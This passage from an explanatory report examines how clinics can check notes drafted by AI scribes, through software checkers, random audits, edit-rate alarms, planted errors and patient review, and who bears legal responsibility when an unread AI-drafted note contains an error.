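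Switching to a different model helps, but not enough. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with a Gemini model instead of the GPT model. One of the Gemini judges flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones, a better balance than any of the eight GPT judges. Part of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, which they could not switch off in the Gemini model. Both Gemini judges were still far better at spotting additions and alterations (95% and 96%) than omissions (55% and 68%).

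### The price of false alarms

The next table applies the rates that Fox and colleagues measured to a hypothetical 1,000 AI-scribe drafts, 50 of which lack a critical fact. The first two rows use rates from their specially made notes. The others use rates from 261 drafts by the three commercial products they had tested earlier.

| Method and source of the rates | Faulty drafts flagged, of 50 | Other drafts flagged, of 950 |
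|---|---|---|
| Separate fact list, test notes | 20 | 26 |
| Single prompt, test notes | 29 | 59 |
| Separate fact list, commercial drafts | 26 | 213 |
| Single prompt, commercial drafts | 43 | 420 |
| Single prompt, commercial drafts, stricter threshold | 16 | 49 |

Commercial drafts leave out many more facts than the test notes did, so the same settings produce far more flags. Some of the 213 or 420 flags would probably point to real omissions, because the researchers' panel applied a strict standard when it cleared the drafts. The commercial rows are also a rougher guide because they count omissions regardless of importance. Still, a vendor's false-alarm rate from its own test set may be several times too low for a clinic's notes, so the clinic has to reset the threshold using its own drafts.

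The time needed to check flags depends on what each flag contains as well as how many there are. With the separate fact list, each flag includes the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so a clinician might settle it in half a minute. At the rates in the first row, 46 flags would take 23 minutes. The single prompt returns only a low score, so someone has to reread the transcript to find out why. At 9.4 minutes per transcript, its 88 flags would take almost 14 hours. The single prompt saves about $400 in computing per 1,000 drafts, but the rereading would cost almost $2,800 if doctors did it at $200 an hour.

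Clinicians who see too many false alarms stop reading them. They may also trust an unflagged draft too much. In the first row, 954 drafts have no flag, and 30 of them (3.1%) lack a critical fact. That is better than the original 5%, but a green tick labelled "checked" would mislead the person about to sign.

### A random audit, step by step

An audit checks some notes thoroughly to estimate how often all of them are wrong. The sample has to be random, because clinicians who choose which notes to submit can avoid their worst ones. This procedure would suit most clinics:

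1. Define which notes the audit covers, such as every note the AI scribe drafted in March.
2. Have a computer pick the sample, and don't swap out visits that were long or noisy.
3. Save the recording, transcript, draft and signed note for each visit. A clinic that deletes audio after a week has to draw part of its sample every week.
4. Listen to the recording and list the facts the note should contain before opening the note.
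5. Look for each of those facts in the draft and in the signed note, then look for support for each statement they make.
6. Ask the clinician about unsupported statements.
7. Grade each confirmed error on a written severity scale.
8. Correct every faulty note in the sample and search other notes for the same fault.

Fox's three grades make a simple severity scale. The descriptions and examples here are illustrations and would need a clinic's own wording.

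| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change treatment or endanger the patient | The note leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin |
| Supporting | The next clinician would want it, but treatment would probably be the same | The note says the back pain began two weeks ago instead of three |
| Peripheral | Makes no difference to care | The note leaves out that the patient drove to the clinic |

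The scale has to be in writing. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade the importance of the same facts without written rules, the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With written rules, two models reached 0.66, although the researchers had also changed the models and the set of facts. An independent clinician using the same rules gave the same grade for 9 of 12 errors and was one grade away on the other three. A clinic could have two people grade a few dozen errors separately and rewrite the rules wherever they disagree.

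The procedure compares both the draft and the signed note with the visit. Errors in the draft measure the software's accuracy, and errors that remain in the signed note measure the accuracy of the whole system, including the clinician's review. If 15 of 300 drafts had a serious error and 6 of those errors remained after signing, the clinicians caught 9 of 15, or 60%. With so few errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

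At the speeds and wages in the earlier examples, reading 300 drafts and transcripts would take 55 hours. That would cost roughly $770 for an outsourced reviewer or $11,000 for a doctor, and replaying the audio would add about 50%. The reviewer could list the discrepancies so that the doctor grades only those.

Software could also help with the audit. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of several language models matched physicians' judgements about whether facts appeared in a summary, and recommends such juries for continuous monitoring. People should still check a random sample of the notes the software passes to find out what it misses.

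### What a sample can prove

Suppose an auditor checks 300 notes and finds no serious errors. If 1% of all the clinic's notes had a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of notes checked. If the auditor finds no serious errors in 60 notes, the limit is about 5%, and for 30 notes it is about 10%.

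When the auditor finds errors in a sample, the estimate of the true error rate is a range. The UC Davis physicians reported serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts, or 5.3%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.4% to 8.2%, or between one draft in 29 and one in 12.

A narrower range requires many more notes. A clinic would have to check about 1,800 notes to estimate a rate of around 5% to within one percentage point. It would need about 430 notes from before a software update and 430 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that the update had raised the rate from 5% to 10%.

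These figures are correct only if the auditor finds every serious error. An auditor who finds only half of them can conclude from 300 apparently clean notes that the true rate is below 2%, not 1%. The figures are also based on treating each note as independent, but notes by the same doctor in the same noisy room tend to have the same faults, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A sample large enough to estimate the clinic's error rate gives little information about each clinician's. If 30 clinicians contribute ten notes each, a clinician with no errors in those ten notes could still have a true error rate of up to 26%. If a manager used the audit to rank staff, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

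An audit also leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. If a clinic signs 5,000 notes a month and 100 are seriously wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about six of the bad notes, and the other 94 or so would stay in patients' records. The audit can show that the clinic needs a better product, quieter rooms or more time for review, but it doesn't help a patient whose wrong dose was outside the sample unless the auditor recognises a pattern and looks for more cases.

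### Alarms based on edits

Between audits, a clinic can track how much its clinicians edit the AI drafts. These data are easy to collect because the software already has both versions of each note. They are a poor measure of accuracy, but a sudden change in the edit rate can show that something has happened.

The alarm should compare each clinician's edit rate with their own past rate. Average edit rates differed so widely between physicians at UC Davis that one fixed limit would flag the same people every week. If a doctor who normally edits most drafts signs 20 in a row unchanged, someone should ask why, because the doctor may have fallen behind and stopped reading. If edit rates jump for everyone on the same day, the vendor may have changed the model or a template, and the clinic should audit some of that day's drafts.

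Edit rates give little weight to the corrections that matter most. Changing one wrong dose in a 400-word note gives an edit rate of 0.25%, while adding a 60-word paragraph for the insurer gives 13%. Flagging edits to drug names, doses, allergies and words such as "no" would be more informative than counting all changed words. Managers should also avoid setting a target edit rate, because a clinician under pressure to edit more can change a word in each note without reading the rest.

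Abridge says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments, and tests new versions of its software directly against old ones, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Clinicians' edits, ratings and comments won't reveal an error they overlooked, such as an omission, but comparing versions could, depending on how the company judges the notes.

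### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test security screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice them. A clinic could test clinicians the same way by adding faulty drafts to their queues, as long as the patients in those drafts are fictional.

Planting errors in real patients' drafts is hard to justify, even though it would make the test more realistic. If the clinician missed an error, the software would have to remove it before the note reached the record, and a fault in that step could harm the patient. A simulated visit is safer. The clinician talks to an actor in the morning and receives the draft among their other work in the afternoon. They know that some of their visits are tests, but not which drafts contain an error.

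Omissions are hard to plant because clinical notes repeat facts. In the notes that Fox and colleagues prepared, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the other notes still contained the fact or no longer read naturally. Whoever prepares a test should search the whole draft for the fact, then ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original whether anything looks odd.

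A clinic can use the same drafts to test a vendor's automated checker, and should include complete notes in the set to measure false alarms. Fox and colleagues have published their 500 pairs of notes for anyone to use. A vendor could tune its product to do well on a public set, so the clinic should add some notes of its own.

Planted errors, like audits, measure a clinic's performance more reliably than one clinician's. If thirty clinicians each receive four faulty drafts a year, the clinic gets 120 results, enough for a useful average. But a single clinician who misses two out of four may usually do better.

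### Patients who read their notes

Patients can help check their notes because they were at the visit and know their own history, medicines and symptoms. Many can now read their notes online. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health care organisations. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the previous year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The mistakes patients called very serious were most often about diagnoses, medical history and medicines.

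Those notes predate the spread of AI scribes, so the figures describe mistakes in ordinary records. They also count what patients believed to be mistakes, and nobody checked each one against the visit. A patient may object to an accurate statement about their drinking. Even so, one reader in five is a lot for notes that a clinician had already signed.

Patients have begun to find AI scribes' errors too. At the end of August 2026, Stanciuc reported that Healthwatch England, an independent body that represents patients, had found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, describes several cases. One patient's scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI scribe recorded that the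 patient had demyelination. In other cases the software confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions.

Dropping "null" turned a reassuring result into a serious diagnosis, and the sentence still read normally. A clinician checking the note hours later might have missed the error, but a patient who had just heard that the scan was clear would be alarmed to read the opposite. Individual reports like these can't show how often AI scribes make such errors.

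Patients are less able to check the technical parts of a note. Few could tell whether a doctor's description of their heart sounds is right, or notice a missing reflex test.

### Who is left out, and how slowly corrections travel

Only 22% of the patients whom Bell's team invited answered the survey, and those who did may be more careful readers than most. People without internet access can't check an online note, and many people with dementia, poor eyesight or limited English can't check one without help. Very ill patients may not have the energy. Other patients notice a mistake but say nothing because they don't want to annoy the doctor they depend on.

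Some of these patients also most need their notes checked. Speech recognition makes more errors with non-native English speakers, who may find it harder to read the note and dispute it. A clinic that counts complaints to find where its AI scribe works badly could wrongly conclude that these patients' notes have the fewest errors.

Patients who do report an error may wait months for a clinic to act. Under HIPAA, an American clinic has 60 days to act on a request to amend a record and can extend that by 30. British organisations normally have a month, which they can extend by two more for complex requests. The law doesn't require clinics to fix a wrong dose the same day, though many would.

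Meanwhile, the clinic may already have sent the incorrect note to an insurer and to a specialist, who copied the diagnosis into a letter. Correcting the original doesn't change those copies. When an American clinic accepts an amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names, as well as anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. To do this well, it needs a list of where the note went. The patient should ask for that list too, and check that their pharmacy has the right dose.

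A clinic can make the patient's check faster and easier by doing it during the visit. Before the patient leaves, the clinician could say aloud the patient's medicines and doses, any allergies, the diagnosis and the next steps, then ask whether they are right. This takes perhaps half a minute and works for people who will never open an online note. It also puts the key facts clearly into the recording, which should help the software. The clinic could give the patient the same points on paper or by text message, with a simple way to reply. These points should come from the draft note, because a separate summary could be right while the note is wrong.

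### The checks compared

The costs in this table come from the studies and worked examples above. The software prices cover computing only, and a vendor would charge more.

| Check | What it sees | When it acts | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, statement by statement | The draft and the transcript or chart | Before signing | From about half a cent per note, plus time spent on false alarms | Omissions and misheard words |
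| Software with a list of facts | The draft and the transcript | Before signing | About 5 to 45 cents per note, plus time spent on false alarms | Many omissions, and misheard words |
| Random audit | The recording, draft and signed note | Days or weeks after signing | 55 hours for 300 notes with transcripts, about 85 with audio | Every error outside the sample |
| Edit-rate alarm | How much clinicians change | Within days | Very little if the software logs edits | Errors that nobody corrects |
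| Planted errors | Whether a person or program catches a known error | During the test | Actors, staff time and careful preparation | Real errors, and kinds of error nobody planted |
| Patients | The signed note and their own memory | When they read it, if they do | Staff time to answer and correct | Examination findings, technical details and the notes of patients who can't or don't read them |

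## Who is responsible for a note nobody checked

Audits, checking software and outsourced reviewers are optional, but a clinician has to sign the note. Regulators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia expect that clinician to take responsibility for the text, whether or not anyone read it. It is less clear what the hospital, the AI vendor or an outsourced reviewer owes a patient harmed by an error, because courts have barely begun to deal with AI scribes.

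### What a signature certifies

Medicare's claims reviewers read doctors' notes to decide whether the programme should pay for the care. Under their instructions on signatures, CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a doctor who signs a note written by a scribe affirms that it adequately documents the care provided. The scribe doesn't have to sign it. CMS's fact sheet for doctors, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), adds that they don't need to record who transcribed the entry. Neither document mentions AI. If Medicare treats an AI scribe like a human one, these rules don't require the note to disclose that software drafted it.

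CMS does not explicitly say that a doctor must read every line of a note before signing it. It defines a handwritten signature as a sign of "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". It explicitly mentions review in two special cases. A doctor who uses a rubber stamp because of a disability certifies that they have reviewed the document, and a doctor who relies on a medical student's note must review and verify it. Still, nobody can honestly affirm that a note is adequate without knowing what is in it. In *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a law journal blog post, Unutzer reads Medicare's regulations as requiring the responsible person to both review and sign each entry.

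If a required signature is missing, or a reviewer doubts that a note is authentic, the reviewer can ask its author for a signed statement. In CMS's suggested wording, the doctor declares the entry "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts that a falsification or omission could lead to civil or criminal liability. A doctor who signed the note without reading it might have to make that declaration a year later, with no memory of the visit.

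Medicare also encourages prompt signing. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, says in its *Signature Requirement Questions and Answers* that it expects doctors in most cases to sign when they provide the service, and that longer delays may need an explanation. A commentator in ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* doubts that CMS has the legal authority for its stricter statements about late signatures. Even so, Medicare's expectations give a doctor with 20 drafts waiting at six o'clock an obvious reason to sign them that evening.

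Even without AI scribes, there is reason to doubt what a signature on a note means. In *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?*, Nair describes reading other physicians' notes and finding that most of the average note was in the chart before the visit began. The physician had added only a line or two for the patient in the room.

### Notes marked "dictated but not read"

Some doctors who lacked the time to check their dictation used to stamp it as unread before filing it. The practice has some merit, according to *Dictated but not read* (2016), an article by the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which defends doctors in lawsuits. The report reaches the chart without delay, and the next reader can see that it wasn't checked.

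When the US Social Security Administration buys a medical examination to help decide a disability claim, the doctor who performed the examination must personally review and sign the report, and is solely responsible for its contents. The agency's regulation *Informing the medical source of examination scheduling, report content, and signature requirements* does not allow a signature entered by someone else, or one on a report marked "not proofed" or "dictated but not read". The regulation is unusually clear, but it covers only the examinations the agency buys.

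Court rulings that depend on the phrase are much harder to find, and most of what lawyers and advisers have written about it is prediction. The CMPA expects courts to ask how long the report went unread and why, and doubts they would accept administrative convenience as an excuse. It says they might hold a doctor to a high standard if the doctor knew colleagues would rely on the unread text. The association has long experience defending doctors, but it cites no judgments to support these predictions.

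AAPC, the American medical coders' association, advises that federal auditors would most likely treat a service documented this way as never provided. That seems too pessimistic, since CMS tells its reviewers to consider the whole record. Medical Economics' *Dictated not read* warns that a patient's lawyer could use a "dictated not read" stamp to persuade a jury that the doctor was too rushed to do the job properly or didn't care.

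General disclaimers don't help either. Beaumont, a Michigan hospital group, found that its doctors were adding a sentence to their notes attributing any typos to voice recognition. It told them the sentence gave them no legal protection and drew attention to possible errors. A line such as "AI drafted this note and it may contain mistakes" would probably have the same effect.

### Ten times the insulin

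The closest decided case concerns human transcription. Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, died in 2008 after treatment at Thomas Hospital in Alabama for a dialysis problem. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) uses the trial to reconstruct what happened.

Juno's doctor dictated a discharge summary that included 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The hospital's American transcription vendor had subcontracted the work to two companies in India, where a typist wrote 80. A nurse then had to prepare orders for the rehabilitation centre that was about to admit her. The original medication forms were unavailable because the records department was scanning them, so the nurse copied the doses from the unsigned summary onto an order form that carried the doctor's signature. The centre gave Juno 80 units. Her heart stopped,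 and she died eight days later without regaining consciousness.

Her family sued the hospital, the vendor and both subcontractors. One of the Indian companies settled just before the verdict. In 2012 the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded $140 million, twice what the family's lawyer had suggested, according to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*. The hospital called the sum excessive in AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012).

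Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so the award reflects how badly the jury thought the defendants had behaved. Jurors heard that outsourcing saved the hospital two cents per line. Officials of the American vendor claimed that the subcontractors followed US accuracy standards, but the subcontractors' officials testified that their companies did not.

Rubin and colleagues do not list the doctor among the defendants. A law firm's account, *Transcription outsourcing leads to woman's death*, cites a local television report that he was not at fault. The Joint Commission (2015), which accredits American hospitals, used the case in a safety bulletin and noted that he had not known the transcription work was sent abroad.

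A doctor who signed an AI scribe's draft with the same mistake would be in a much weaker position than Juno's doctor, who never approved the typed dose because the nurse bypassed him. A doctor who signs "80 units" unread has approved it, and every other defendant could point to that signature. The verdict shows that a jury will hold a hospital and its contractors responsible when they skip the doctor's check, but not how a jury would divide the blame if the doctor had the chance to check and didn't. Other courts also don't have to follow one county jury's verdict.

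In a 2022 update to its bulletin, the Joint Commission warned that clinicians who edit speech-recognition text themselves often don't review it carefully.

### What regulators ask of clinicians

Professional guidance on AI scribes generally requires clinicians to check the notes. Ahpra, which registers health practitioners in Australia, holds them responsible for checking that AI-generated records are accurate and relevant. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care takes the same position in its 2025 guidance. In Canada, the medical regulators of Ontario and Alberta tell physicians that they remain responsible for what an AI scribe puts in the record.

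NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing requires clinicians to review the output, but it also requires their organisation to follow a national safety standard, DCB0160. Under the standard, the organisation must name a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and explain how it controls them. The guidance warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims that arise from these products, and that there is little case law on this.

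Texas has written the duty to review into law, but more narrowly than many summaries suggest. SB 1188, which also restricts where clinics store records, lets practitioners use AI "for diagnostic purposes", including recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners who do so must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. These AI provisions took effect in September 2025.

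In Texas, the duty to review is a condition of using AI for diagnosis. An AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis the clinician never mentioned probably counts as diagnostic use, but one that only writes up the conversation may not. A clinician would be unwise to rely on this distinction, because a draft that turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one arguably counts too, and the clinician can find that out only by reading it.

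| Source of the duty | Who has it | What they have to do | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS's manual | The treating clinician | Affirm by signing that the note adequately documents the care | Medicare refuses payment or refers the case for fraud |
| Social Security regulation | The examining doctor | Personally review and sign the report | The agency does not accept the report |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes | Review all records created with AI and tell patients | State penalties or professional discipline |
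| Australian and Canadian professional guidance | The clinician | Check the AI-generated record | Professional discipline |
| NHS England's guidance | The clinician and the organisation | Review each output, and assess and monitor the risks | Professional discipline, and claims against the organisation |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for reading a note. Ontario doesn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they have read a note. According to a legal blog post on Mondaq, the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, asked her own doctor to review the AI scribe's notes after an appointment.

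### Medical device rules

Regulators require the makers of many medical devices to show that their products are safe, but they mostly don't require this for AI scribes. American law excludes most record-keeping and administrative software from its definition of a device, and products that only draft notes generally go on sale without review by the Food and Drug Administration. Health Canada looks at a product's intended medical purpose, and scribes that only document the visit have generally stayed outside its licensing system. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats an AI scribe as a device if it proposes diagnoses or treatments of its own, but not if it only transcribes and summarises.

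England's position is muddled. In its guidance, NHS England treats products that write summaries with generative AI as likely medical devices and advises buyers to look for at least Class I registration, the lowest level. Yet Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that the medicines regulator had not classified these products as devices. Class I registration is also weak evidence of safety, because the manufacturer assesses its own product.

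Chloe Jacklin, an NHS doctor, explains in *AI Scribes* that people consider these products fairly low-risk because a clinician verifies what they produce. If clinicians don't read the drafts, that argument for light regulation fails.

The US health department's IT office has also proposed loosening the rules for electronic record systems. Developers would no longer have to test their designs on doctors and nurses or provide "model cards" that explain how an AI tool was built and tested. Abridge broadly supports the proposal. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians object to losing the model cards, and the College warns that unclear information could increase liability costs. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the office told KFF Health News that the proposal was still in the regulatory process, according to HealthDay.

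The change may matter less for AI scribes than has been argued. The model cards are for AI tools that advise clinicians, and a product that only drafts notes may not count as one. Regulators also say few clinicians ever opened the cards.

### Who would pay for a mistake

Suppose a clinician says 8 units of insulin and the AI scribe writes 80. An outsourced reviewer passes the draft, the clinician signs it unread, and a nurse gives a dose that kills the patient. No public ruling deals with these facts. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this doesn't mean there are none. Parties often settle such claims privately. The lawsuits patients have filed publicly are about recording without consent.

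The family would have a strong case against the clinician. Unutzer explains that a malpractice claim normally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury caused by the breach, and damage the law recognises. American courts have held that doctors have a professional duty to keep competent records, and that failing to do so can cause an injury such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

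The clinician would find it hard to disown the note. The CMPA warns that a court may draw an adverse inference against a doctor who challenges the accuracy of their own record. A doctor whose signed note describes an examination that never happened would have to defend the note or admit to signing it without reading it.

Some lawyers go further and apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine to AI scribes, according to *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026). The doctrine made surgeons answerable for everyone in the operating theatre, as in the 1949 Pennsylvania case *McConnell v. Williams*. It is an unreliable basis for a general prediction because some states have abandoned it, as the Texas Supreme Court did in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* in 1977. But the family wouldn't need the doctrine, since the clinician's own failure to read the dose could be negligent.

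A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself. Juno's family argued that Thomas Hospital had ignored its own procedures. A future plaintiff might argue that a hospital bought an AI scribe, booked so many patients that nobody could read the drafts, and never audited the notes. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, but the hospital's appointment records and software logs would be useful evidence.

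The outsourced reviewer could be liable too. The Juno jury found the transcription companies negligent, and the CMPA thinks a transcriptionist would probably share responsibility for a negligent error. Collecting damages from a company abroad may be difficult, as with a data breach.

Even the nurse who prepared Juno's paperwork might face questions. Rubin and colleagues point out that neither the nurse nor anyone at the rehabilitation centre queried a fairly large dose. According to the CMPA, a doctor who relies on a report that they know nobody has reviewed may also become a defendant. When a note is signed without being checked, the next reader has no warning that nobody reviewed it.

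### How contracts protect the vendor

The patient has no contract with the AI vendor, so the family would have to show that the vendor was negligent or that its product was defective. The vendor would reply that it supplied a draft and the clinician was supposed to check it. No court has yet publicly tested that defence for an AI scribe.

The hospital's contract with the vendor usually favours the vendor. Shryock reports that vendors typically limit their liability for documentation errors. Jacklin describes hold-harmless clauses, under which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible, as common to all AI scribes. That may be an exaggeration for a market of more than 110 products, but a buyer should expect to find such a clause.

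These clauses determine how the hospital and the vendor divide the cost of a claim, but they don't stop the patient from suing the vendor. Suppose the patient's family wins $1 million from the hospital, and the vendor was half to blame. Without such a clause, the hospital could try to recover $500,000 from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, say $50,000, the hospital recovers at most that and bears at least $950,000. Under the broadest clauses, the hospital also has to reimburse the vendor for anything the family wins from it directly.

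In *Transcription expert warns risk managers about errors*, two specialists recommended that hospitals have their transcription service agree to pay for any harm caused by an error it introduced, even one it made while trying to correct a doctor's mistake. A hospital could ask an AI vendor for the same promise, though a small practice is unlikely to get it.

Insurers have so far focused on whoever signs the note. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, warns that doctors may be tempted to spend less time reviewing notes as they get used to the software. Clinicians should ask their insurer whether their policy covers AI-drafted notes and whether cover depends on proof of review. A one-click statement that the clinician reviewed the note may not be enough because, according to Shryock, lawyers increasingly see it as weak evidence.

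The CMPA advises clinicians who find an error after signing a note to tell anyone who may have relied on it and to add a signed and dated correction that leaves the original visible.

### When signing unread becomes fraud

Courts have punished doctors for signing work they never looked at, but the known cases come from radiology. A jury convicted Rajashakher Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist, of fraud and obstruction of justice for signing tens of thousands of reports without reviewing many of the images (Justice Department, 2011). He received four and a half years in prison.

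Computer logs helped convict a teleradiology executive. In eight months he signed more than 70,000 reports but opened digital images fewer than 5,900 times, according to AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm exec headed to jail*. He therefore viewed the images for at most about one report in twelve.

In the second case, contractors in India drafted reports for The Radiology Group, an American company whose own radiologists were supposed to review the images independently. The Justice Department alleged that some of the radiologists "rubber stamped" the drafts. The company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, settled for $3.1 million under the False Claims Act, which penalises false bills to the federal government. A settlement doesn't bind courts in other cases, but lawyers at Reed Smith warn that bills for interpretations a radiologist only signed off on could attract scrutiny.

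These cases don't apply directly to AI scribes. A radiologist bills for interpreting the image, so a radiologist who never looks at it hasn't done the work. A GP who signs an unread note has usually still seen the patient. The GP's bill is false if it charges for something that didn't happen, such as a longer visit or managing an illness the patient doesn't have. An invented physical examination matters less for billing than it used to, because since 2021 the charge for an American office visit has depended on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent.

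Not having read a note would be a poor defence under the False Claims Act, which doesn't require intent to defraud and covers people who act with reckless disregard for whether a claim is true. Overlooking one sentence would hardly count as reckless, but a doctor who signed thousands of notes within seconds of opening them, while the software kept adding billable diagnoses, would be at greater risk.

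### Does blame produce a check?

Critics say that holding clinicians responsible without giving them time to read the notes only decides in advance whom to blame. Jacklin objects to making clinicians liable for engineering faults. Sarah Matt, a practising physician, told Medical Economics that many clinicians had no say in buying the software. Shryock reports that 42% of 103 physicians polled at an April 2026 webinar said an AI scribe saved them no time on a typical day. These doctors have to take the time for checking notes from something else.

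Matt nevertheless thinks the clinicians who sign the note are responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Paul Forman, a family physician in Ontario quoted on Mondaq, agrees, although he values the software. Will Falk, a Canadian policy researcher, points out in the same post that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. Defenders of the rule can add that only the clinician saw the examination, and that having one accountable signer keeps everyone from assuming somebody else checked the note.

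The defenders are right about findings that nobody said aloud, but their argument doesn't cover a dose that the clinician stated and the software got wrong, because anyone with the recording could catch that error.

The threat of a lawsuit gives clinicians little reason to check each note, and professional pride and concern for the patient probably give them more. A clinician who signs 20 notes a day for 250 days a year signs 5,000. One more minute on each would take 83 hours, worth almost $17,000 at $200 an hour. Few clinicians can expect the extra reading to save them that much in damages, particularly since insurers pay most malpractice awards. Unutzer considers a successful claim over any one AI-generated note unlikely, because the software has to make a serious error, the doctor has to miss it and the patient has to suffer harm as a result.

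In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. By that rule, the clinician would be responsible for an examination the AI invented, because the clinician can delete it in seconds. The vendor would be responsible for software that keeps confusing two drug names, because it can fix the fault once for every customer. The employer would be responsible for a schedule that leaves no time to read the notes. Making the clinician pay for all three gives the vendor and employer less reason to fix the problems they control.

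The critics' conclusion therefore holds for errors that clinicians can't realistically prevent, but not for the rest. A clinic could keep one signer per note and still hold other people responsible for the conditions in which that person signs. Neither side has produced data on whether clinicians miss fewer errors under one liability rule than another.

### Time, shared liability, audits and labels

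Protected review time is the most direct remedy but also the most expensive. Reading 20 drafts of 400 words each takes 33 minutes, as long as 1.4 appointments in an eight-hour day. Rotenstein's estimates of extra visits and revenue imply about $77 per visit. At that rate, a clinic that gave up those appointments would lose roughly $2,100 per clinician each month, more than twice what ScribeEMR charges for outsourced review. The real loss would be smaller, since clinicians already read some of their drafts during working hours.

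Regulators have set minimum times for medical work before. The same Social Security Administration regulation that rejects unread reports requires scheduling at least 30 minutes for a general medical examination and 40 for a psychiatric one, and directs state agencies to watch for overbooking. It sets no minimum time for reading the report. A rule for AI scribes could set one for reading notes, but managers might shorten visits to make room, and reserving time doesn't guarantee that anyone reads attentively.

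Sharing liability with the vendor would cost the clinic less, at least at first. The contract could make the vendor pay for fabrications and misheard words while the clinician stays responsible for findings nobody said aloud. The clinic would have to keep the draft and the recording to prove which kind of error occurred. Vendors would probably raise their prices and cover only notes the clinician had reviewed, so the clinic would have no protection for an unread note.

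A duty to audit would fall on the organisation that chose the product and controls the schedule. Jacklin wants independent audits of AI scribes and published error rates. The Joint Commission complained in 2015 that health care had too few quality programmes for documentation, and cited surveys in which critical error rates for edited speech-recognition text reached 22%. Checking 300 notes against their transcripts would take a reviewer about 55 hours, so all but the smallest clinics could do it once a year.

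Some clinics would hesitate to audit their notes, because a patient's lawyer might demand the results. Many American states shield certain internal quality reviews from lawsuits, but the protection varies. A regulator that wants honest audits should make clear that it won't punish a clinic for finding errors unless the clinic ignores them.

The simplest remedy is to disclose that nobody has reviewed a note, but current rules discourage this. A doctor who stamps a report "not read" risks having it rejected or held against them, while one who signs the same unread text without saying so may face no consequences. A disclaimer on every note doesn't help readers, because it doesn't show which notes were checked.

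A temporary label would be more informative. The record system could mark each draft "AI draft, not yet reviewed", remove the label when the clinician approves the text, and alert the clinic if a draft is still unreviewed after two days. It should also stop staff from copying medicines or billing codes out of an unreviewed draft. A label alone might not be enough. The nurse used Juno's discharge summary even though it was unsigned, because she couldn't get the original forms.
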